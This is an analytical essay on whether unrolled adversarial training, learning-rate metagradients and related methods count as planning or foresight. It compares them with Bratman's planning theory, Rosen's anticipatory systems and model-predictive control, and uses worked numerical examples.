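Bratman starts from the role that plans play in people's lives. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he says that plans settle practical questions about the future. His example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get to the airport, so he still has to work that out. It also has to fit his other plans. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend then, so he compares the cab and the bus on speed, convenience and cost. When the time comes, the plan will normally control what he does. Until then, he is disposed not to reconsider it unless something relevant changes.

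Bratman's explanation is that deliberation takes time and people need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for an artificial agent. A filter removes options that conflict with the agent's existing plans, but an override lets through those that are important enough. The paper reserves the word "plan" for something the agent has adopted, as opposed to a recipe it merely knows.

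Unrolled adversarial training has no plans of this kind. The simulation doesn't restrict the next generator update, which can undo the previous one. A tuned learning-rate schedule seems closer to such a plan because it settles every later step size in advance, but it is more like a recipe that the training program follows. It leaves no details to fill in and no further problems to solve, and nothing that happens during the run can change it.

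*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) criticises Bratman from the perspective of reinforcement learning. It proposes that planning means using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions. On this view, the simulations people use to compare ends already include the means, so people don't choose an end first and look for means afterwards. This definition fits a learning-rate schedule, which contains a decision for each future update. It fits unrolled adversarial training less well, because the program simulates the discriminator's updates but no later decision about the generator.

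### The argument for the planning view

The case for calling unrolled training planning can be written as four premises:

1. The inner-loop code predicts what would follow from a choice of meta-parameters.
2. The metagradient depends on that prediction.
3. The outer loop improves the choice because of the metagradient.
4. Improving a choice by means of a model's prediction of what would follow from it is planning.

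Premise 1 holds only if the simulated updates stand in for updates that are still to come. It fails for online hypergradient descent, which differentiates through a step that is already over. A critic could also object that running updates is not the same as predicting them, but one run can serve as a model of the next. The restarted runs of Maclaurin and colleagues work this way, much as a cook might boil one egg to find out how long to boil another.

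Premise 2 is true by construction, because the formula for the metagradient contains derivatives taken at every simulated state. Methods can still differ in how much of the prediction they use. When Metz and colleagues blocked the derivative through the discriminator's updates, the generator's updates accounted for the predicted later discriminator but not for their own effect on it. Similarly, taking an umbrella because of a forecast shows foresight even though the rain doesn't respond to the umbrella. But a discriminator does respond to the generator, so the blocked version predicts only some of the consequences of a change.

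Premise 3 needs a qualification. A small enough step against the metagradient improves the simulated score, but the real result can be worse, as it may have been when Metz and colleagues simulated a single step. That would still be planning, though bad planning. Sutton and Barto describe maze programs whose models lacked a shortcut that opened after 3,000 steps. The more these programs planned, the less likely they were to discover it. The premise fails outright when something else makes the change, as when Naganuma and colleagues cut the learning rates after a run diverged.

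Most of the dispute is over premise 4, which resembles Sutton and Barto's definition but concerns a choice rather than a policy. The premise also leaves open how many options a planner must consider.

### Planning without a list of options

Bratman compares the cab with the bus, and a chess program examines different moves. A metagradient calculation runs through one course of training and computes only the effects of very small changes to it. This can be a serious limitation. In the two-weight example, the outer loop could get stuck at equal learning rates, although trying a few unequal pairs would soon have found a better one.

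Robotics researchers have nevertheless long regarded this kind of calculation as planning. *CHOMP* (Zucker, Ratliff and colleagues, 2013) presents a gradient-based method that starts with a complete path for a robot, which doesn't have to be feasible, and repeatedly adjusts it. A related method, STOMP, tries random variations of the path instead of using gradients. *OpenSCvx* (2026) puts both in the same class of trajectory optimisation methods.

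Wu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *PrismPlan*, treat optimisation as one of three kinds of motion planning, alongside random sampling and graph search. They tested six planners on 1,800 problems, with a limit of two seconds per problem. On a robot arm with seven joints, the best sampling planner solved 98% of the problems, and the planners that refine a single path did much worse when they had to start from scratch. On a two-armed robot with 14 joints, sampling solved about 90% of the feasible problems, while each search or optimisation planner solved less than a third. Refining a single path is thus often a worse way to plan, but Wu, Liu and Wang still count it as planning.

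The parallel with training is closest for robots that use a learned world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, write this prediction as

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

where a(t) is the action at step t. The most direct gradient-based planner runs the model through a whole sequence of actions, measures how far the last state is from the goal, and differentiates back through every step to improve the actions. If h replaces F and the meta-parameters replace the actions, this is the same calculation as unrolled training.

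In one test, Psenka and colleagues had planners push a T-shaped block into position. Successful paths often have to move away from the goal first, so greedy strategies fail. They compared the direct method with the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences and concentrates on the best, and with their own planner, GRASP. GRASP also adjusts the intermediate states and adds noise to them, to avoid getting stuck in poor local solutions. The table gives success rates over 500 trials per setting, with success judged inside the learned model.

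| Planner | 40 steps | 50 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy method | 61.4% | 30.2% | 2.8% |
| Gradient through the whole sequence | 51.0% | 37.6% | 6.4% |
| GRASP | 59.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |

Sampling explicit alternatives worked better over 40 steps and worse over longer horizons. All three methods did badly over 80 steps. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) changed how the world model is trained. Their gradient-based planner then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on a range of navigation and object-moving tasks in a tenth of the time.

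*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) traces gradient-based planning back to 1960. Its own planner uses gradients to improve a few explicit alternatives. A trained policy proposes five short action sequences, the planner improves each with one gradient step through the world model, and the robot carries out the first action of the best sequence. This takes 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for the usual sampling planner. Starting from a good policy, it scored higher on average than the sampling planner over 24 tasks, but with a weaker policy it often did worse.

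They also removed parts of the planner to see what each contributed. On a reaching task, the policy on its own scored 2,117. Planning without the gradient step, which leaves only the choice among the candidates, scored 2,362, and the full planner scored 4,348. Most of the improvement therefore came from the gradient step's small changes to the candidates, not from choosing among them. When a simulated humanoid had to run, the same three versions scored 458, 496 and 531, so the gains were smaller and more evenly divided. On a button-pressing task, the gradient step appeared to hurt performance, although the results varied widely between runs.

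A gradient compares alternatives in that it ranks all small changes to all the actions at once, but it can't detect a much better option further away. A definition of planning that required distinct options would exclude many robot planners as well as unrolled training, and it would be odd to apply that requirement only to training.

### Policies, actions and starting points

Sutton and Barto's definition also requires a policy, and not every meta-parameter is one. LOLA literally meets this requirement, since it adjusts an agent's policy. The learning rate for a single update is more like an action, because it affects how the state of training changes. A schedule of learning rates is then a very simple policy that chooses each action based only on the update number. The rule in online hypergradient descent is a better example of a policy because it responds to the latest gradients, but it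 isn't produced or improved using a model.

A weight vector can have several roles. If the network controls a robot, its weights determine a policy. Each change to a generator's weights is an action, because it is a move in a game against the discriminator, though the weights themselves are not a policy. MAML's starting weights are harder to categorize when the network only classifies images. They determine where the inner loop begins, so they are neither an action within that loop nor a rule for choosing one.

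This is easy to fix mathematically by adding an imaginary first update whose only action is to set the weights. But the same trick would turn any adjustable number in any simulation into an action. An engineer who improves a lens's shape by differentiating through a simulation of light passing through it would then be planning in the same sense. Premise 4 already has this consequence, because it requires only a choice and a prediction. The planning view is stronger when the meta-parameters are already actions or policies, as in LOLA or a learning-rate schedule.

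### Foresight without planning

Foresight here means using a prediction of a present choice's later consequences to guide that choice. It does not require a policy, a stored plan or a commitment. Planning in the broad sense does not always involve foresight. For example, one of Sutton and Barto's planning methods picks states and actions at random, simulates one step from each, and updates its estimate of how good the action is. This can improve a policy for situations that never arise, at a time when there is no present choice to guide.

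To count as foresight, a prediction must affect what the system does. A program could simulate ten discriminator updates, record the predicted score in a file and then train the generator in the ordinary way. Even an accurate forecast would not be foresight in this case, because it would have no effect on the generator.

Planning and foresight also require more than behaviour that suits the future. Spieler and Behnke describe robots that practise inside a world model and then act on a fixed policy without consulting the model again. They say this can count as offline planning, but the resulting policy is purely reactive. If someone altered the world model after training so that it predicted a fall to the left, a robot that had learned to step left would still do so. The language model of Tandon and colleagues is similar in that it takes only greedy steps while it reads.

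These cases suggest a minimal test, which is whether the choice would change if the predicted consequence changed. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* uses similar evidence to detect planning. In the experiments it discusses, a first choice affects which options are likely to be available for a second. If people simulate the second stage before choosing, changing its probabilities or rewards should change their first choice, and many experiments find that it does. A system that acts from habit would also change its behaviour after enough disappointing results, so the test has to change the prediction without letting the system learn from new outcomes. The choice should also change in the direction the new prediction favours, since a fault in the program could also change the choice.

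Unrolled training passes this test because the metagradient for the first learning rate depends on the simulated second update. At the greedy schedule in the two-weight example, the second rate is 0.918 and the metagradient for the first rate is about +60, so the outer loop lowers the first rate. If the second rate is 0.1 instead, the second update removes the whole error in x. The metagradient is then −0.73, and the outer loop raises the first rate to remove more of the error in y. The greedy derivative is zero in both cases because it does not depend on the second update.

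Online hypergradient descent fails the minimal test because it calculates the next learning rate from the last two gradients, regardless of what the next update would do. An ordinary gradient step passes only for its immediate effect, since it would change if the predicted loss right after the step changed, but not if the effects of later steps changed. The test therefore needs a stated horizon, and the foresight it detects can be very short.

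### How far the disagreement is about words

| Standard | Unrolled adversarial training | Restarted runs that tune a schedule | MAML's starting weights | Online hypergradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton and Barto: a model improves a policy | Yes, if changing the generator is an action | Yes | Only if the weights count as a policy or action | No |
| Moerland and colleagues: a model and a local solution | Yes, if training is an MDP | Borderline | No, closer to model-based reinforcement learning | No |
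| Bratman: commitments that organise later choices | No | No | No | No |
| Minimal test of foresight | Yes | Yes, for the next run | Yes while training them, no in later use | No |

The disagreement is partly verbal, since followers of Bratman and followers of Sutton and Barto could agree on every number in an unrolled training run and still disagree about whether to call it planning. Bratman and colleagues call AI's techniques for working out sequences of actions extremely useful, and their own design includes a component for finding means to the agent's ends. An unrolled calculation could do some of that component's work without any of the commitments that surround it in their design.

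But the definitions also lead people to expect different behaviour. An agent with plans in Bratman's sense will often keep to an earlier decision when a slightly better option comes along, because reconsidering takes time and effort and its other plans depend on that decision. Unrolled adversarial training recalculates at every generator update and has no tendency to keep to earlier decisions. Someone who heard that it "plans" and concluded that it would stick to one course over thousands of updates would be factually wrong. The dispute between Bratman and *Plans, Planning, and Intention* is also about more than terminology, since it concerns whether people settle on their ends before they work out the means.

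Premise 1 is also partly an empirical claim, because the inner-loop code predicts the consequences of a choice only to the extent that the simulated updates match the ones that actually follow.

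## Whether the simulation is an exact model of the training process itself

A simulation of training can run the same code as the training itself, whereas a weather forecast relies on equations that only approximate the atmosphere. This is one reason to call the simulation an exact self-model, which would mean that it matches what will happen, that it is a model of training rather than simply more training, and that the process it models is the one that runs it.

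### Recovering a run exactly

The best case for exactness is REPLAY, the algorithm Engstrom and colleagues use to compute metagradients for very large models. The backward pass needs the states of training in reverse order. Standard software for computing derivatives records every elementary operation, which would take terabytes even for a toy network that classifies handwritten digits. Saving only the state after each update takes less space, but still too much for a large model.

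REPLAY saves a few states and recomputes the rest. If training is deterministic, rerunning it from a saved state reproduces every later state. Engstrom and colleagues make it deterministic by fixing the order of the data and every other source of randomness. REPLAY divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. To go backward, it reruns the last segment, divides that into k smaller ones, and repeats the process on the last of these until it has k consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through these states, deletes them, and moves on to the preceding group.

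With 1,000 updates and k = 10, the segments contain 100 updates, then 10, then one. The program holds about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and it runs the training four times in total. For T updates, storage grows in proportion to k log_k(T), and the program runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times.

REPLAY can compute an exact metagradient because the training run it recovers has already finished, but the outer loop uses that metagradient to change a different run. When Engstrom and colleagues altered images to damage a classifier, every outer step trained a new model from new random weights on newly shuffled data, so each metagradient was exact for the run it came from but an estimate for the next one.

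Their data selection method adds another approximation. The number of copies of a training example is a whole number, so the final loss has no derivative with respect to it. They therefore differentiate a substitute procedure that gives every example an adjustable extra weight at one chosen update. When all the extra weights are zero, the substitute run is identical to the real one. But its derivative describes the effect of adding a tiny amount of an example at that update. The outer loop adds or removes a whole copy, so the derivative only approximately predicts the effect of that change.

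### Batches, new data and the end of the simulation

Simulating updates that have not happened yet is harder, because each will use a random batch of data and the simulation may use a different one. A computer chooses batches with a pseudo-random rule, so a program could often avoid this mismatch by running the rule in advance. Metz and colleagues saw no need to match the batches. They tried reusing one batch for all the simulated discriminator updates and drawing a new batch for each, found no significant difference, and settled on a single batch. Matching the batches exactly can even be a drawback, because the outer loop might then adapt its choice to chance features of those batches. Maclaurin and colleagues changed the random seed between runs to avoid this.

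A more basic obstacle is that some of the training data does not exist yet. A language model that keeps learning while it reads will update its weights on texts its users have not yet supplied. No copy of the training code contains those texts, so predicting the updates would require predicting what people will write.

The simulation also covers only the updates up to its horizon. If it simulates the next ten updates, even perfectly, the score after the tenth has to stand in for all later training.

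### Exact derivatives that are little use

An exact derivative may still not help the outer loop. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of standard training procedures were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

This can happen in the two-weight example if training lasts for 100 updates at a constant learning rate of 0.25. Each update multiplies x by −1.5, so the run diverges. The derivative of the final loss with respect to the learning rate is about 1.1 × 10^39. The largest number that the common 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10^38, so the computer records infinity. The true derivative has the right sign, since the learning rate should be lower, but its size is not a useful guide to how much lower.

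A finite derivative can also be unhelpful if it changes rapidly from one setting to the next. If the gradient of a score never changes by more than β per unit of distance, moving against the gradient by 1/β times its length lowers the score by at least the gradient's squared length divided by 2β. When β is very large, a decrease is guaranteed only for a tiny step.

Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if its metagradients change slowly enough to be useful. To estimate this, they train one model with the original settings, one with a small change to the settings, and one with twice that change. They then check, for each weight in the network, whether the second half of the change moved it in the same direction as the first half. They average the results over all weights, counting those that moved further more heavily, to get a score between −1 and 1.

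They used this measure to compare versions of a small image classifier, with the pixels of 1,000 training images as the meta-parameters. The standard versions were not metasmooth. To make them so, it was crucial to scale down the network's final outputs and to move the layers that normalise its internal signals from after the nonlinear functions to before them. The most metasmooth versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, which were not always metasmooth. Metasmoothness also strongly predicted how much the outer loop could change the loss.

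The engineers changed the training procedure so that its derivatives would be more useful, whereas forecasters usually improve a model by making it more like the thing it represents. If someone then trains with the standard procedure, the simulation is no longer an exact model of that training. It can still be a good one, since the altered images also damaged classifiers trained with a standard procedure.

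### The curse of unrolling

A simulation of ten updates gives the exact derivative for a run that stops after ten. For a run that continues until the weights settle, it can give a worse estimate than a simulation of one update. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) analyses this problem for quadratic losses. An inner loop approaches a single best set of weights, and an outer loop needs to know how those final weights depend on a meta-parameter. As the simulation gets longer, the weights approach their final values, but the derivative may move away from its correct value before approaching it.

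The two-weight example can show this too. Let the meta-parameter be the curvature in the y direction, c, which has been 1 so far, and let every update use a learning rate of 0.1. After t updates,

y = (1 − 0.1c)^t

and the derivative of y with respect to c is

−0.1t(1 − 0.1c)^(t−1)

If training continues for long enough, y ends at zero for any value of c near 1. The correct derivative of the final y with respect to c is therefore zero.

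| Simulated updates | y | Derivative of y with respect to c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.100 |
| 5 | 0.590 | −0.328 |
| 10 | 0.349 | −0.387 |
| 20 | 0.122 | −0.270 |
| 50 | 0.005 | −0.029 |

The value of y improves at every update, but the derivative gets worse for about ten updates. It takes 35 updates for the derivative to be closer to zero than it was after one. At first the factor t makes the derivative grow, because a change in the curvature affects every update. Later the factor (1 − 0.1c)^(t−1) outweighs it and the derivative shrinks, because the weight converges to zero regardless of that change.

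Scieur and colleagues derived a limit on the error that contains the same two factors. The learning rate with the best guarantee for the weights is 2/(L + ℓ), where L is the largest curvature and ℓ the smallest. At that rate, the limit on the derivative's error can rise before it falls. Its peak, as a multiple of its initial value, is roughly proportional to the condition number. The number of updates needed to reach the peak is about equal to the condition number, so about 1,000 updates for a condition number of 1,000. Learning rates below √2/L avoid the initial rise, but training then converges more slowly.

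That guarantee for small rates assumes that the meta-parameter does not affect the gradient at the starting point. In the two-weight example it does, which is why the error rises even though 0.1 is less than √2/10. The faster Chebyshev method, which has the best possible guarantee on quadratic losses, still reached a similar peak in error, though after far fewer updates.

Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, extended the analysis beyond quadratics. They assume that every update brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor ρ, which is less than 1. After k updates, the error in the derivative is at most

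ρ^k · D + k · ρ^(k−1) · Γ · E

where D is the initial error in the derivative, E is the distance from the starting weights to the final ones, and Γ depends mainly on how quickly the derivatives of the update rule change from one state to another. The second term can grow before it shrinks. It arises because the calculation uses derivatives taken at the states along the way instead of at the final weights. Early in training these states are still far from the final weights, and the resulting errors accumulate.

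Their remedy is to run the early updates without differentiating through them. This also saves computing time, because passing a derivative back through an update takes about three to four times as long as running the update. In the time it takes to run 500 updates and differentiate through them all, a program can run 800 and differentiate through the last 400. Starting each inner loop from the previous solution has a similar effect, since it avoids most of the early updates. Mehmood and colleagues note that their formula gives only an upper limit and that its assumptions may not hold in practice. The assumptions generally fail for deep networks, because training from different starting weights leads to different final weights.

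Whether a simulation is exact depends on which future it is supposed to predict. If a run really does stop after ten updates, its derivative is correct and needs no adjustment. For some other purposes, leaving part of the simulation out of the derivative makes the derivative more accurate. This works for meta-parameters that shape the final solution, but it can't help with the first learning rate in a schedule, because that rate acts only in the first update, which is left out.

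### Modelling training or just doing it

A simulated training update may use the same code, weights and data as a real one, so it is less obviously a model of anything than a toy bridge, which differs from a real bridge.

In *On strong anticipation*, Stepp and Turvey (2009) use a test from the philosopher Ronald Giere, under which X is a model of W if a system S uses X to represent W for some purpose P. They add that the relation must run in one direction, as a map represents a town but not the reverse. Unrolled adversarial training fits this description because the program uses simulated discriminator updates to represent how the discriminator would react, in order to choose the next generator update.

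Metz and colleagues contrast unrolled training with an older suggestion, giving the discriminator several real updates before each generator update. Both methods could perform the same ten discriminator updates, starting from the same weights and using the same data. In the older method, the program keeps the result, so the updates are part of the discriminator's training rather than a representation of it. In unrolled training, the program discards the result after using it to choose the generator's update. Whether the updates are a model therefore depends on how the program uses them, not on the arithmetic.

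One run can have both roles. When an engineer tunes a schedule by restarting training, each run produces a working network. The engineer could keep that network in case no later run produces a better one, and still use the run's metagradient to improve the next run.

An exact rehearsal of the final training run would be pointless, because a run with the same settings, data, starting weights and random seed would produce the same network, and the engineer could simply keep it. Discarding a rehearsal makes sense only if the next run will be different, usually because its settings have been improved. A useful rehearsal is therefore an exact copy of the final run only if nothing needed to change.

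In *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, Chrisley suggests that a state may count as an anticipation if it guides behaviour in the way that anticipations do, as when a state makes him put out a hand in time to catch a ball. He adds that this doesn't depend only on how an observer describes the state, since nobody can make a stone anticipate by deciding to see it that way. By this standard, the simulated discriminator is an anticipation, because it changes the generator's next update without anyone having to interpret it. This could answer the objection that only the engineer uses the simulation to represent anything, and that the program just carries out instructions.

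### Anticipation with and without a model

In *Anticipatory Systems* (2012, first published in 1985), the theoretical biologist Rosen studied systems that contain predictive models of themselves or their environment and use the predictions to control their present behaviour. Strictly speaking, he wrote, this behaviour depends on future circumstances, which science normally rules out because a cause cannot come after its effect. A predictive model avoids the problem because the prediction exists in the present. Rosen wanted to understand such systems whether or not their models were good, so a simulation does not have to be exact to fit his general description.

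Dubois (2008), in *New Trends in Computing Anticipatory Systems*, quotes Rosen's condition for anticipation in the strict sense: the model must be perfect and the environment constant or periodic. Rosen called systems with imperfect models "quasi-anticipatory". Unrolled adversarial training belongs in that group because its simulated discriminator updates differ from the real ones that follow.

Dubois distinguishes between weak anticipation, in which a system relies on predictions from a model, and strong anticipation, which the system itself builds or embodies. In a simplified form of his notation, a strongly anticipatory system follows a rule such as

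x(t+1) = A(x(t), x(t+1), x(t+2))

in which future states appear on the right-hand side as well. In the weak version, predictions from a model take the place of those future states.

Stepp and Turvey give a physical example with two lasers, in which light from the first drives the second. Let x describe the first laser, which also receives its own light back after a delay τ, and let y describe the second:

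dx/dt = −ax(t) − b sin x(t − τ)

dy/dt = −ay(t) − b sin x(t)

The first equation, written for a time τ later, has the same form as the second. Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap between y(t) and x(t + τ) shrinks at rate a. The second laser therefore comes to do what the first will do τ later, even though the first behaves chaotically and nothing in the apparatus simulates it.

At first sight, unrolled training resembles strong anticipation because the future states come from the system's own update rule. But the program applies that rule to a copy of the discriminator, and only then changes the generator. The information about the future comes from the copy, so this is weak anticipation, and a more accurate copy would not make it strong. A closer match to the strong form is implicit gradient descent, in which the gradient comes from the new weights instead of the old ones:

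new weights = old weights − a × ∇L(new weights)

The new weights appear on both sides of the equation, so the program has to solve for them. In the y direction of the two-weight example, the solution is y/(1 + a), which never overshoots zero, however large the learning rate. This method can use the gradient at the next state without a separate simulation of training, but only one step ahead.

### The missing outer loop

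An accurate simulation may not model the process that runs it. The table shows what four methods include and omit.

| Method | What the simulation includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled adversarial training | Discriminator updates against a fixed generator | Later generator updates |
| LOLA | One ordinary step by the other agent | Any look-ahead by the other agent |
| Restarted runs that tune a schedule | Every update of one run | Later changes to the schedule |
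| Starting weights for learning while reading | Every update on a known text | Later changes to the starting weights |

In unrolled adversarial training, the simulation updates the discriminator but holds the generator fixed. In the real run, the generator changes between discriminator updates. With a horizon of ten, the last simulated discriminator therefore shows how the discriminator would respond if it had time to adapt to the present generator, not what the real discriminator will be ten updates later.

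For the generator, the simulation is a model of its environment, which also fits Rosen's description. The program that trains both networks contains a model of one part of itself, the discriminator's training, but not of the procedure that looks ahead.

When an engineer tunes a schedule by restarting training, the simulation includes every update of the inner loop. The final run has no outer steps, so the simulation leaves none out. The outer loop, however, does not model its own future steps. It is greedy, because each step follows the metagradient at the current settings, which accounts for the whole inner loop but not for later outer steps. An engineer could add a third loop that differentiates through several outer steps, but that loop would be greedy in the same way unless a fourth loop differentiated through its steps.

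### The regress of self-models

Chrisley describes the general form of this problem. If a system's next state depends on both its present state and its own prediction, a complete model of the system must include that prediction. If the system uses this complete model to make its predictions, the model must contain a model of itself, and so on without end. Chrisley sets this case aside and focuses on systems with less complete models. He also argues that a system's anticipations are part of the system. If so, a training program that simulates only its inner loop does not model all of itself.

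Suppose someone extended unrolled adversarial training to simulate the generator's future updates as well as the discriminator's. If the simulated generator took ordinary steps, the prediction would be wrong, because the real generator looks ahead. If the simulated generator also looked ahead, each of its updates would need its own simulation. With a horizon of ten at every level, the first level would contain ten generator updates, the second 100 and the third 1,000, and the levels would never end because each update requires simulating ten more.

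A fixed end to training would stop the regress. No updates follow the last one, so computing it takes only the work of one ordinary update. Computing the second-to-last update also requires simulating the last, which makes two in total. Computing the third-to-last requires simulating both later updates, including the simulation inside the first of them, which makes four. The work doubles with each step back from the end, so with 20 updates left, choosing the next one would take as much work as 524,288 ordinary updates. Complete self-prediction is logically possible in this case, but it soon requires too much computation to be practical.

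Another approach is to look for a future that remains correct after the system has taken it into account, much as implicit gradient descent solves for its next weights. There may be more than one. Dubois gives the example

x(t) = 4x(t+1)(1 − x(t+1))

If x is 0.75 now, both 0.75 and 0.25 satisfy the equation for the next value. The number of possible futures doubles at each step, so the system needs a further rule to choose among them.

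Later training is easier to predict when it does not itself look ahead. The language model of Tandon and colleagues, for example, updates its weights as it reads, with no outer loop running. A simulation can therefore include every kind of update that will occur, and only the text will be new. The program that sets the starting weights has a complete model of how the language model will learn, but not of how the program itself will continue to adjust those starting weights.

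A self-model does not have to be complete to be useful. Someone who sets an alarm because they tend to oversleep is predicting their own behaviour without simulating all their future thoughts. Unrolled training can likewise contain a partial self-model when the simulated updates belong to the same program as the outer loop. The simulation can also be exact when the choices are fixed and the data are known. But it does not include the outer loop's later choices, so it is not an exact model of the whole process that uses it.

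## Comparison with model-predictive control

The simulation in unrolled training leaves out the outer loop's later choices. Similarly, model-predictive control (MPC), which engineers use to run chemical plants, cars and robots, simulates a sequence of future actions but not the replanning that will later revise them. Many engineers call MPC planning, so it is a useful standard for judging whether unrolled training counts as planning. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017) quotes a description of the idea from a 1967 book on optimal control by Lee and Markus. Interest in MPC surged after 1978, when researchers began to recommend it for industrial processes with hard limits on what the equipment can do.

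### The control loop

An MPC program repeats four steps:

1. Measure the present state of the system, which engineers call the plant.
2. Use a model to find the sequence of N actions with the lowest predicted cost.
3. Carry out the first action only.
4. Measure the state again and return to step 2.

If s(k) is the state and a(k) the action at step k, the problem in step 2 is to choose a(0), …, a(N−1) to minimise

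ℓ(s(0), a(0)) + … + ℓ(s(N−1), a(N−1)) + V(s(N))

where s(0) is the measured state and the model predicts the rest through s(k+1) = F(s(k), a(k)). There are usually limits on the actions and states as well. The function ℓ gives the cost of each step, and V is the terminal cost.

The terminal cost represents the costs beyond the horizon. Without it, a controller that plans ten steps ahead would not account for any costs its actions cause at step eleven. The ideal terminal cost would be the lowest total cost achievable from each state over an unlimited future. As Rawlings and colleagues point out, a controller with a short horizon would then do as well as one with an infinite horizon, but anyone who knew this function could work out the best action directly and would have no reason to use MPC. Engineers therefore settle for a function that is accurate near the target state, and they often require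 the planned sequence to end in that region.

In one of the book's examples, the state is a single number, each action adds to it, and actions must lie between −1 and 1. The cost of a step is ½(s² + a²), the terminal cost is ½s², and the horizon N is 2 steps. Starting from s = 1, the best sequence is −0.6 and then −0.2. The program applies −0.6, which brings s to 0.4. It then solves the problem again and applies −0.24 instead of the −0.2 from the first solution. The model was exact and nothing disturbed the system. The action changed because the horizon moved forward and now includes a step that the earlier calculation left out.

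### Matching the parts

| Training | MPC |
|---|---|
| The network's weights and the optimiser's memory, such as momentum | State of the plant |
| Meta-parameters, such as learning rates | Actions |
| Update rule | Dynamics, F |
| Meta-objective | Cost |
| Number of simulated updates | Horizon, N |
| One outer step | One improvement to the planned actions |

*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) uses the same two equations for tuning a training run and for learning to control a physical system. One equation describes how the state changes, and the other sums the losses from every step. A meta-objective that scores only the final network also fits this form, because the final score equals the starting score plus the sum of the changes from each update.

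Researchers have long treated training itself as something to control. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) describes work that derives learning rates from optimal control, with the weights as the state. The resulting strategy uses the largest allowed rate far from a minimum and lowers it once random fluctuations dominate. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (2026) also makes the learning rate the control signal and adds a penalty for effort. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) looks for schedules that minimise the error at the end of training. It notes that schedules chosen to reduce the error most at each step can be much better than constant ones, but don't generally give the best final result.

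The parts therefore match well. But optimal control is a broader field than MPC, and much of it produces a complete schedule in advance. MPC differs in that the program measures the state after each action and plans again.

### When the run departs from the plan

In the two-weight example, learning rates of 0.1 and then 1 bring the loss to zero. Suppose that a disturbance, such as an unusual batch of data, leaves x at 0.05 after the first update instead of zero, with y at 0.9 as expected. If the second rate is a, the final loss is

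½[10 × 0.05² × (1 − 10a)² + 0.9² × (1 − a)²]

which is lowest at a = 1.06/3.31, or about 0.32.

| Second learning rate | Final x | Final y | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as planned | −0.45 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 0.32, after planning again | −0.11 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0, no second update | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

Keeping to the plan gives a higher loss than stopping early, because a learning rate of 1 multiplies the small new error in x by −9. Planning again can't bring the loss to zero with only one update left, but it avoids most of that increase.

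Here the end of training stays fixed, so the horizon shrinks from two updates to one. Diehl, Bock and Schlöder (2005) study control problems of this kind in *A Real-Time Iteration Scheme for Nonlinear Optimization in Optimal Feedback Control*. They point out that if the system behaves as the model predicts, the first solution already contains all the later actions, and the practical reason to recalculate is to respond to disturbances. Revising the training schedule is therefore unnecessary if the final run exactly repeats the simulated one.

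Replanning with a moving horizon can even do harm. Consider a program that always simulates the next two updates, scores only the loss after the second, and starts every calculation from rates of 0.1 and 1. In the undisturbed example, it first applies 0.1, which leaves x = 0 and y = 0.9. Rates of 0.1 and 1 would again give zero loss two updates later, so the metagradient is zero and the program applies 0.1 again. This repeats indefinitely, so the program never applies the rate of 1, and y shrinks by only 10% each time. MPC usually avoids this because its objective includes every step, so finishing early gives a better score. Starting from the unused part of the old plan would also help here, since that part begins with 1.

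### Which methods plan again

Unrolled adversarial training follows the MPC loop by running a new simulation from the current weights before every generator update. It also uses a finite horizon for the same reason as MPC. Metz and colleagues would ideally score the generator against a fully optimised discriminator, but finding one for every update would take too much computation, so they use K simulated discriminator updates.

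The main difference is that an MPC program usually chooses a separate action for each step of the horizon, while this method chooses a single change to the generator and simulates what would happen if the generator then stayed fixed. LOLA, the rule for influencing another learner, also recalculates from the current parameters at every step, but it simulates only one update ahead.

Restarted runs do use a true sequence of actions, the learning-rate schedule, but every calculation starts from the beginning of training, and the final run follows the schedule whatever happens. Control engineers call this open-loop control. *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks* (2023) similarly solves the equations of learning repeatedly to improve a control signal for the whole course of training. If a disturbance like the one in the example hit an open-loop run, the loss would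 end at 1.01.

A single fixed learning rate is one value rather than a sequence, like the diameter of a pipe, which an engineer chooses once and which then affects everything that flows through it. When Vicol and colleagues derive the gradient of such a setting, they write it as a separate copy for each update, but the copies must all be equal, so the rate can't respond to anything that happens during training. MAML optimizes the starting weights, which correspond to the plant's initial state, whereas MPC normally has to take that state as given.

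Online hypergradient descent responds at every update but has no model of what comes next. Among control systems, it most closely resembles a thermostat, which reacts to the latest reading.

Replanning does not require metagradients either. *Improving Hyperparameter Optimization by Planning Ahead* (2021) uses MPC to search for good training settings. A group of neural networks predicts how well different settings would work, and the program simulates sequences of choices to decide what to try next. The paper calls this planning. The networks are a learned approximation, whereas unrolled training can run the actual update code.

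### One optimisation step at a time

Unrolled adversarial training takes one gradient step on its objective before moving on, while step 2 of MPC calls for the best sequence of actions. Many MPC programs don't have to find the best sequence, however, which makes this difference less serious.

In *From linear to nonlinear MPC*, Gros, Zanon and colleagues describe the reason as a "real-time dilemma". The plant keeps changing while the program calculates, so the measurements behind an exact solution are out of date by the time it is ready. The alternative is an approximate solution based on the latest measurements.

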